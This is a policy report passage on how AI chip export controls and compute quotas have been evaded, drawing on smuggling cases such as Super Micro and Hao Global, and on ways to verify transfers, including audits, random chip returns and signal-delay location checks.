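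With only a few developers, each carrying out one or two frontier runs a year, there might be a few dozen large sales of training permits annually, and a small office could examine every one. The usual objection to requiring approval, that officials cannot keep up with a busy market, would hold for inference allowances if thousands of companies traded them every day.

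## How have transfer controls been evaded?

No country has run a general system of compute quotas, so the evidence on evasion comes from US export controls, much of it from criminal cases. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that people on both sides of a sale supported the same false account.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor described in the indictment as a broker and "fixer". The alleged scheme began around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has since dismissed Sun and cut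 ties with the other two.

Each man faced one count of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. They also faced counts of conspiring to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers, many of them assembled in the United States. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026) reports that the servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to China in unmarked boxes. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads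 guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the buyer in Thailand and names the final recipient as Alibaba, which denies having received the servers.

In December 2025 a US Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China. Sun and another broker had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and Sun allegedly made false statements to the officer. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

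On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to the three conspiracies and to obstructing justice under a plea agreement. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to start on 2 November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it has moved to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang was still a fugitive in October. The allegations against Liaw and Chang remained untested in December 2026, and both men are presumed innocent.

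If the allegations are true, requiring both companies to confirm each sale would have made no difference, because the buyer and people who could speak for the seller were part of the scheme. A second approver inside the selling company, as in the EU's carbon market, would help only if that person was honest and could safely refuse a senior colleague.

An outside approver might have asked why one Southeast Asian company needed so many servers. But if the buyer was in Thailand, nobody needed a US licence for the first leg, because BIS added Thailand to its list of licence countries only in November 2026. The first official check described in these accounts came about seven months after the shipments of spring 2025. It was then too late to stop them, and the inspector could easily have left with a correct count of serial numbers, which would show where the stickers were but not necessarily where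 the servers were.

### A shell buyer in Texas

Buyers can evade transfer controls even when the seller is honest. In the case of Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, nobody has accused the North Carolina supplier of taking part.

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014, but it did nothing until October 2024, when it began buying H100s and H200s while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025). By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that prosecutors traced more than $50 million in payments to companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Hsu and the company both pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US attorney called it the first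 conviction in an AI diversion case.

Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips must not leave the United States without a licence, then shipped them under false descriptions, some through Singapore and Malaysia. Chips worth about $50 million reached China, and the authorities say they stopped chips worth about another $100 million from leaving.

This case shows that a receiver's promise offers little protection if the receiver exists only to break it. It also shows a gap in the licensing system. The sale from North Carolina to Texas was domestic, so it needed no export licence. The later export did need one, but the goods were shipped under a false description, so BIS had no application to refuse. A registry that covered domestic sales would have recorded a company with no history acquiring the equivalent of up to 5,100 H100s in about eight months, though someone would still have had to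 notice and ask where the money came from.

Prosecutors charged two other men in related investigations after agents seized more than $30 million worth of chips from warehouses in New Jersey. One allegedly hired workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The other allegedly helped recruit inspectors for mislabelled goods and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China, which would mean the inspectors were not independent of the people whose goods they were checking.

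### Onward shipment through Singapore and Malaysia

When chips pass through several countries, each government sees only part of the journey. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company registered there, since February 2025. The country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, describes servers that companies under investigation bought and sent through Singapore to Malaysia. The police wanted to know whether the servers then went elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore.

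They could not answer that from Singapore's own records, so they asked the United States and the destination countries for information. The ministry says that Super Micro, which it describes as a relevant supplier, cooperated only to a limited extent, and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI produced little. Super Micro replied that it had engaged with every request from Singapore and that Megaspeed had never been its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*.

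In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information during the inquiry and barred her from returning. The investigation of the company and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

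On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, citing the risk of diversion. Companies on the list face extra licensing requirements, and the department is likely to refuse applications to supply them. Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it as a conduit (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The two governments are now working on a way to share information.

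None of this proves that Megaspeed diverted chips, but it does show the limits of a receiving state's consent. Singapore could prosecute a false declaration under its own fraud laws, and between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with fraud and other offences. But it needed foreign records to find out whether a declaration was false. A shared registry would have given investigators in both countries the same serial numbers to look for.

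### How many chips reached China?

The CNAS report on chip smuggling estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little of the smuggling can be observed. The estimate is also two years old and covers only part of the period in the Super Micro indictment.

As a rough check, the table converts the sums in later cases into numbers of H100s at $31,250 each, the price used earlier for the Malaysian consignment.

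| Case | Value | Equivalent in H100s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro: shipments to China, late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 16,300 | Alleged |
| Super Micro: everything the Southeast Asian company bought, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | Alleged |
| Hao Global: chips that reached China | $50 million | 1,600 | Prosecutors' estimate, after guilty pleas |
| Arrest of a technology executive in California, 2026 | $300 million | 9,600 | Alleged |

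Hao Global's chips and the Super Micro shipments of spring 2025 come to about 18,000 H100s. Counting all of the Southeast Asian company's purchases and the Californian case raises the total to about 91,000. The higher figure assumes every server went to China, which prosecutors may not be able to prove. Some of the servers contained B200s, which cost more than H100s, so the number of physical chips may be lower.

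These totals cover more than one year and exclude smugglers who have not been caught. They are consistent with CNAS's range for 2024 but cannot confirm its median. If the allegations hold up, the bottom of that range looks too low as a guide to 2025, because a few weeks of Super Micro shipments alone would exceed it.

Until the end of 2025, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was good evidence of smuggling, but BIS has since begun approving sales, so the chip may have arrived lawfully. Newer estimates of diversion that count chips in China therefore have to subtract the licensed ones, which is difficult because neither the US nor the Chinese government publishes a list of serial numbers.

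### Renting chips that never move

A Chinese company that cannot buy H100s may be able to rent them in Malaysia, and this business grew as the export rules tightened. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly because data centres there were supplying computing power to China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Whether this counts as evasion depends on how one reads the old rules. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The text did not expressly mention rentals, but BIS now maintains that it always covered them.

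WilmerHale describes the older restriction more narrowly. According to BIS, it applied when the Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, though many may have relied in good faith on its earlier advice that renting out computing power was outside the export rules.

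On paper, the rule of November 2026 controls remote access to large volumes of compute. BIS (2026) presents it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s, applies to the total that a data centre supplies to companies based in China and the other listed places, so five Chinese customers with 200 H100s each would exceed it. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

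The rule's legal basis is less certain. BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when the rule came out. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A company that loses business because of the rule could then argue in court that BIS has authority over goods but not services.

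### Checks on cloud customers

The new rule leaves much of the checking to companies. A data centre must find out whether people or companies from the restricted places directly or indirectly own or control its customers. The chip exporter must keep records of those checks, as National Law Review explains. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping.

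The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Suppose the Malaysian firm rents 2,000 H100s to a start-up in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a company in Shanghai. The start-up's owners may have no ties to China, so a check of its shareholders would find nothing. The Malaysian firm would have to ask what the start-up was using the chips for and who was paying for the work.

Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks as moderately effective. These checks are good at revealing hidden owners before a sale but do not show what happens afterwards. Comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business is cheaper, but a shell company can always declare a plausible business, and Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low.

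### Auditing the computation supplied

An auditor can also check how much computing power a provider has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit. They give it a medium rating for effectiveness, and note that it is new to export control and fairly intrusive. The basic calculation is:

computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Take a customer, owned by a Chinese company, that has a contract for 700 H100s for 30 days, just under the limit. At 40% utilisation (an illustrative figure), it should receive:

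700 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Now suppose that the provider's logs show 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP for this customer, more than four times as much. The auditor can turn the formula round to estimate how many chips the customer really used:

3.1 × 10^24 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000) ≈ 3,000 chips

Even if the customer's software had been efficient enough to reach 100% utilisation, which no real training run achieves, the customer would have needed about 1,200 chips. The contract must therefore be wrong, and the customer was above the limit of 758.

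This audit depends on honest logs. A complicit provider could record the extra work under another customer's account or list the chips as idle. The auditor therefore needs to account for every chip in the building. If it contains 10,000 H100s, the contracts cover 7,000 and the provider reports 1,000 idle, then the other 2,000 are in undeclared use. Electricity records can help show whether chips reported as idle were running.

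A customer could pass an audit and still have done a lot of computation, because the limit is on capacity, not use. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s for a year could, at the same utilisation, perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP without exceeding the limit. That is about nine times the largest training run that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow.

### Splitting orders

Buyers can split rentals as well as purchases. A customer might try to stay below the limit in the remote access rule by renting from several data centres.

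BIS has partly dealt with this by adding up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which, according to Morrison Foerster, share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. That should catch a large training run spread over several sites, because the sites would have to work together. The rule is less suited to catching the use of finished models, because separate copies can answer users' questions in unlinked data centres. A limit on each customer's total compute across all providers would close that gap, but providers would have to report what they supply to each customer.

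Random checks work surprisingly well against splitting. Suppose that officials fully investigate a random share p of the orders below a threshold, including the buyer's owners and source of money. If a buyer splits its purchase into n orders, the chance that officials investigate at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of orders | If officials check 1% | If officials check 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
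| 20 | 18% | 88% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

When a buyer splits its order into more parts, officials are more likely to examine at least one, but they may not recognise it as part of a larger order. If a different shell company with a convincing front places each part, officials may investigate several and still miss the connection.

### False losses

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly meant to make missing chips look present. A quota would create the opposite incentive, to report working chips as lost or destroyed. None of the cases above involved this, which is unsurprising because US law currently sets no limit on how many chips a company may own.

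Large false claims of chip failure would be conspicuous because few chips ordinarily fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, and usually between about 30 and 60 if failures are independent. A report of 500 failures would warrant an inspection.

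Small exaggerations of chip losses are harder to catch. At the rate recorded by one supercomputing centre, owners of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would replace about 91,000 a year. If they all overstated their losses by a third, about 30,000 working chips would disappear from the registers each year without any single owner looking suspicious. One centre's rate is also weak evidence of what is normal worldwide, since a company that runs its chips hotter or harder may honestly lose more. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would be a better safeguard than comparing statistics.

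### Stock that nobody declared

A registry can track chips only once they have been recorded in it. In Epoch AI's figures, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had identified the sites of only 15% of frontier AI chips, or about 3 million, although it looked only for large data centres and used public sources.

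Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the computing power needed for a violation fell, finding hidden chips would be the first part of an AI agreement to become unworkable. Smaller sites are harder for satellites to spot and employ fewer people who might talk. If owners failed to declare 1% of the world's chips, the 202,000 undeclared chips would be enough for 20 sites of about 10,000 chips each or 2,000 sites of about 100.

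They also see a reason for optimism. If every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, the number of hidden chips will not grow beyond what existed at the start.

Smuggled chips would be among the least likely to appear in the first declarations, because declaring them would mean admitting to having them. A treaty could offer an amnesty to owners who came forward by a certain date. This would reward past smuggling, and the US government would probably dislike it, but without an amnesty the register would start out wrong about the chips that are most important to find.

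### Which safeguards each method defeats

Two willing conspirators can defeat the sender's and the receiver's consent together.

| Method | Sender's consent | Receiver's consent | An approver | Physical checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver conspire to send chips onward | Defeated: the sender is in the scheme | Defeated: so is the receiver | Effective only with evidence from outside the deal | Effective if inspectors test the machines and do not rely on labels |
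| Shell company buys from an honest seller | Defeated unless the seller investigates the owner and the money | Defeated: the shell company confirms | Effective if the sale needs approval and officials investigate the buyer | Effective if someone visits the buyer in time |
| Restricted user rents chips | No help: the sale itself was honest | Defeated if the data centre wants the business | Effective if rentals need approval and the real customer is known | Location checks find nothing wrong; an audit of computation may |
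| Buyer splits an order | Defeated: each sale looks small | Defeated: each buyer confirms | Effective if officials add up purchases by beneficial owner or check at random | Little help unless inspectors trace the chips to one site |
| Owner reports working chips as lost | Not involved | Not involved | Can question unusual numbers | Effective if the owner must hand in broken chips, or inspectors find the "lost" ones |
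| Owner never declares its stock | Never asked | Never asked | Never sees the chips | Effective only after someone has found the site |

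## How can a transfer be verified?

Physical checks can reveal some kinds of evasion that paperwork cannot, but each works only at certain stages. The 10,000 H100s bound for Malaysia would spend days or weeks in boxes, when officials would depend almost entirely on documents. The chips would then spend years in racks, where officials could also test them electronically once they were running.

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are, all of which they think could be in use within about a year.

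| Check | When it works | What it can prove | Effectiveness | Invasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Departure, transit, receipt | The parties gave matching accounts of the sale | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Receipt and later | The chips that inspectors tested were in the building that day | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | After installation | Nobody has visibly removed equipment from the room | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
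| Video walkthrough | Receipt and later | The machines on camera match the list | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return | After installation | The owner could produce particular chips within a day or two | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Once the chips are online | A chip is within a certain distance of a server | High | Not invasive |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not test results. "High" means a method is hard to evade even for a well-funded buyer with links to a state, and "low" means a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. They also judged costs qualitatively, giving dollar figures only for signal delay.

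BIS has too few people to do much of this itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still not be enough. They propose that BIS accredit private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet.

### Departure and transit

An auditor tracing documents starts with a random sample of chips. For each one, the auditor compares the licence with the order, the invoice, the buyer's end-use statement and the export declaration, which the exporter files electronically before shipping. The names, quantities and destinations should match. After the shipment, the auditor also compares the licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's records.

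If the documents for the Malaysian consignment all matched, the auditor would know that a carrier had collected crates described as holding 10,000 H100s and delivered them to the right warehouse, but not what was in them. Testing a sample before departure, as American laboratories must for H200s going to China, provides some evidence of the contents, but somebody could still swap the chips on the way.

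Chips also get harder to trace with each resale. A few big distributors handle many of the chips that Nvidia and the server builders do not sell directly, and sell them to many small resellers around the world. Tracing every chip through these companies would require records from several countries. Avellar and Grunewald therefore limit document tracing to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which leaves out the resellers that smugglers are likely to use.

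Electronic checks don't work while chips are boxed, because the chips have no power or network connection and cannot respond to a signal. If a crate goes to the wrong warehouse, officials may notice only when the chips fail to come online.

The same is true of chips in storage, such as the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. The servers in the Super Micro case were also supposedly in storage, which would have been a convenient explanation for why none of them responded. An approver could set a deadline for every chip to first come online, such as 60 days after delivery, and send an inspector to look at any that missed it.

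### Receipt

Before an on-site inspection, the data-centre firm would submit its licence, a list of the chips' serial numbers, a plan of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors would then look for a random sample of the chips on the list.

Inspectors need a reliable list from another source for comparison. BIS knows how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, but not how many the buyer still has, and its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. A visit can be useful even without a good list. If a firm has supposedly received 10,000 H100s but its building has room for only 2,000, inspectors have good reason to investigate.

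Because of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet, check the labels for tampering and confirm that the machines work. A stronger test is attestation, in which the company switches on a chip and the chip signs a random number with its secret key. A dummy server with a copied sticker would fail this test. Attestation takes longer than reading labels, so inspectors could read many labels and test fewer chips.

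On-site inspections take a lot of staff time, and Avellar and Grunewald would keep them mainly for high-risk exports. An inspection also confirms only where the chips were at the time, and the firm could start moving them later the same day.

Video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate a convincing live feed. Each fixed camera should be in view of another, which would record anyone covering or moving it. The cameras also need a built-in digital certificate to show which device the pictures came from. The cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not on sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with certificates, but could not confirm that it also records the place and time.

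In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and follows an auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. These requests make it difficult to substitute a recording, but the auditor still sees only what the camera shows.

### How many chips to check

Nobody wants to test all 10,000 chips, and a random sample is usually enough to reveal a large loss. If a share m of the registered chips is missing and an inspector checks n of them:

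chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 5% are missing, 59 checks give a chance of about 95%:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If only 1% are missing, it takes about 299 checks to get the same chance. If 60 chips in 10,000 are missing, as in the earlier example, it takes just under 500.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the total number of chips, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. The same 59 checks would reveal a 5% loss among a million chips, so large owners need far fewer checks per chip than small ones.

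The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The register lists every chip that should be there. Sampling cannot reveal the loss of a chip that was never on the list.
- The inspector chooses at random, and the owner does not learn the choice in advance.
- The owner cannot fetch a missing chip from elsewhere before the check.
- The inspector always recognises a fake. If fakes work half the time, finding a 5% loss takes 119 checks instead of 59.

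Inspectors can also take small samples repeatedly. With 59 checks, the chance of discovering a 1% loss is only about 45%, but repeating the checks every quarter with a new random sample raises that chance to about 91% over a year. One missing chip could be an honest mistake, so the usual response should be a fuller count rather than a fine.

### Calling chips back

Random returns would let BIS check chips without sending inspectors to them. BIS would name certain serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return them. BIS would investigate if a chip arrived late, showed signs of tampering or did not arrive. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

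The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a well-prepared smuggler might get one chip back within 48 hours. Getting dozens back through customs at short notice would be much harder. A 24-hour deadline would therefore be better than a 48-hour one, and a few large requests would be better than many small ones. Avellar and Grunewald would also require the owner to use an established courier, whose records would help show where the parcel came from.

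They expect returns to add only slightly to the number of faulty chips that data centres already swap. That depends on the share of chips sampled. At the failure rate they cite, the Malaysian firm would replace about 45 of its 10,000 chips a year, so a single request to return 59 would more than double its swaps. If BIS instead drew 59 chips from 200,000 across several companies, the burden would be light, but the sample would probably miss a loss at any one company. If the Malaysian firm had lost 500 chips and nobody else had lost any, BIS would need about 1,200 checks to find one of them.

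BIS could reduce the disruption by lending owners replacement chips. It would also need secure storage at each embassy and people who can tell a genuine H100 from a replica.

### Location from signal delay

Once a chip is online, officials can check its location without visiting the building or removing any hardware. The IAPS study *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several methods and describes signal delay as the most promising.

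A trusted "landmark" server at a known place asks the chip for a signed response and measures how long it takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the measured time covers both directions:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a response from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not in any Chinese province. As Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the test rules out places that are too far away. It does not give an address, but a second server could narrow the area. If one in Singapore got a response after 4 milliseconds, the chip would also have to be within 400 km of Singapore.

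The real distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because internet traffic takes detours and the chip needs time to sign the message. Every millisecond lost this way adds 100 km to the maximum. CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always to tell southern Malaysia from Singapore or one data centre from another nearby.

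An owner can delay a chip's response, but this only makes the chip look farther away. A smuggler gains more by speeding the response up with a direct private line. If officials accept any response within 25 milliseconds to allow for indirect routes, a chip in Hainan with such a line to Kuala Lumpur could respond in about 19 milliseconds and pass. The limit therefore has to be strict, which requires landmark servers close to the approved data centres. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of these servers near high-risk countries, along with a registry of where each chip should be. They also warn that anyone who took control of a server could falsify its measurements.

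If a smuggler extracted a chip's secret key, another device in Malaysia could respond to location checks on time while the real chip ran in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

The basic technique works on existing hardware. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a demonstration on an H100 that a small team of software engineers built in a few weeks with readily available software. This suggests that chips already abroad could get the technique through an update. The demonstration does not show how well the technique would work against an owner trying to cheat, or across hundreds of thousands of chips.

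### Nvidia's own software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The Malaysian firm would probably be one of these neoclouds.

A program on each server collects technical data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses signal delay to assess whether chips are where they should be. Customers can then show BIS which chips they have and where they are during an audit.

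TecnoAndroid reports that the software supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers attestation only for the last two. The 10,000 H100s are Hopper chips, so Nvidia would receive data about them without the same cryptographic proof that it came from the right hardware. The H100 demonstration suggests the limit is in the software rather than the chip.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The company also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to cooperate, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

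A smuggler will not install the software, so detection depends on Nvidia noticing that a chip it sold has never appeared in the system. To notice this, Nvidia needs to know which chips each customer should have, and it may not know if the chips have passed through several resellers.

### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for advanced chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence package, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

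The bill was still not law in early December, although congressional leaders had reportedly cleared it for the final package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century.

The bill may not require chip tracking, although people often describe it as a chip-tracking law. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be signal-based location checks or just periodic audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea adds that companies' existing security practices could count, and that the Secretary of Commerce could waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness. The law's effect would depend largely on which mechanism the department chooses.

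Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic". Rehman has no legal training, but the point is good, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and the sampling calculation then no longer holds. The Commerce Department could solve this in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, would pay people to report smuggling. A person whose original information led to a successful case would receive between 10% and 30% of the fines collected, or $10–30 million from a $100 million fine. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports and 60 days to open an investigation after receiving a credible report. Employers could not dismiss or harass employees for lawfully reporting violations.

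The Senate passed this bill in May 2026. It then went to the House, where there was no sign of a vote by early December.

Rewards for whistleblowers could work well against schemes that paperwork fails to catch. Fitting out a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers takes many people, and any of them could become rich by reporting it. Rewards would be less effective against a small operation run by people who trust each other, or against a government whose citizens would risk prison by contacting BIS.

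### Security, cost and sovereignty

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, although nobody has yet shown that the software can catch smugglers.

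Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, shares the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's worry about hackers, and also argues that owners could defeat location features by routing signals through other computers. The rerouting argument is weak against checks that measure signal delay, because every detour makes a chip look farther away, but it is stronger against software that relies on internet addresses. On hacking, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that could limit how a chip works. That should reassure a customer who fears that the US government could turn off its chips, but location data could still leak.

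The technology is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The upper figure is about the price of 400 H100s. These estimates do not include following up when chips stop responding. If 1% of a million exported chips were offline at any time, officials would have 10,000 chips to ask about, most of them probably broken or in storage.

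Hoefer also expects location checks to burden mostly honest companies while smugglers evade them. He would rather have the government vet customers and supervise resellers more closely. In his example, a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He is right that location does not reveal the user, so location checks need to be combined with customer checks and audits of the computing power each customer receives. But customer checks end at the sale, so they cannot replace location checks.

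Foreign governments may see the system as an American intrusion. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies that there are any. Sending chips to an American embassy for inspection could be just as unwelcome, because a company would have to hand its equipment to a foreign state.

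Baker is more optimistic, because states have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. He roughly estimates that inspections for an AI treaty would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, provided the rules covered only large-scale AI development in data centres. However, states agreed to nuclear inspections by treaty, whereas the Chip Security Act would be an American law that other countries had no part in writing.

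Under a treaty, China would have little reason to trust measurements from servers that Nvidia ran. Each side could run its own landmark servers and test the other's chips directly, though both would have to trust the keys inside those chips. China would have to be satisfied that neither Nvidia nor the US government had kept copies of the keys in Nvidia's chips.

### Finding chips that are not on the list

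Inspections, returns and signal checks all start from a list of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitoring listed chips and tracking new ones will remain manageable, even if a dangerous AI model eventually needs far fewer chips. The weak point is hidden chips, which are hard to find because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else one finds such equipment |
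|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor area, so its cooling equipment looks far too big for the building. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images for data centres found every one above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small number, but the result is consistent with the difference in visible cooling equipment.

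Electricity records have a similar weakness. A constant demand of 10 MW is noticeable, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories also have this demand. A demand of 0.1 MW is typical of millions of medium-sized businesses.

Small clusters can still do a lot of computation. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach their draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100 could in about four months.

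Ownership records help show how many chips might be hidden. Epoch AI did not trace 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Smuggling might explain much of that remainder. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, though some of those may be among the 1.12 million that Epoch AI already attributes to China.

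A cluster of a million chips, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, would be almost impossible to conceal. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively hides the site, for example by disguising its cooling equipment. Their analysis uses only public research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than it suggests.

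## Can the chip itself enforce an authorisation?

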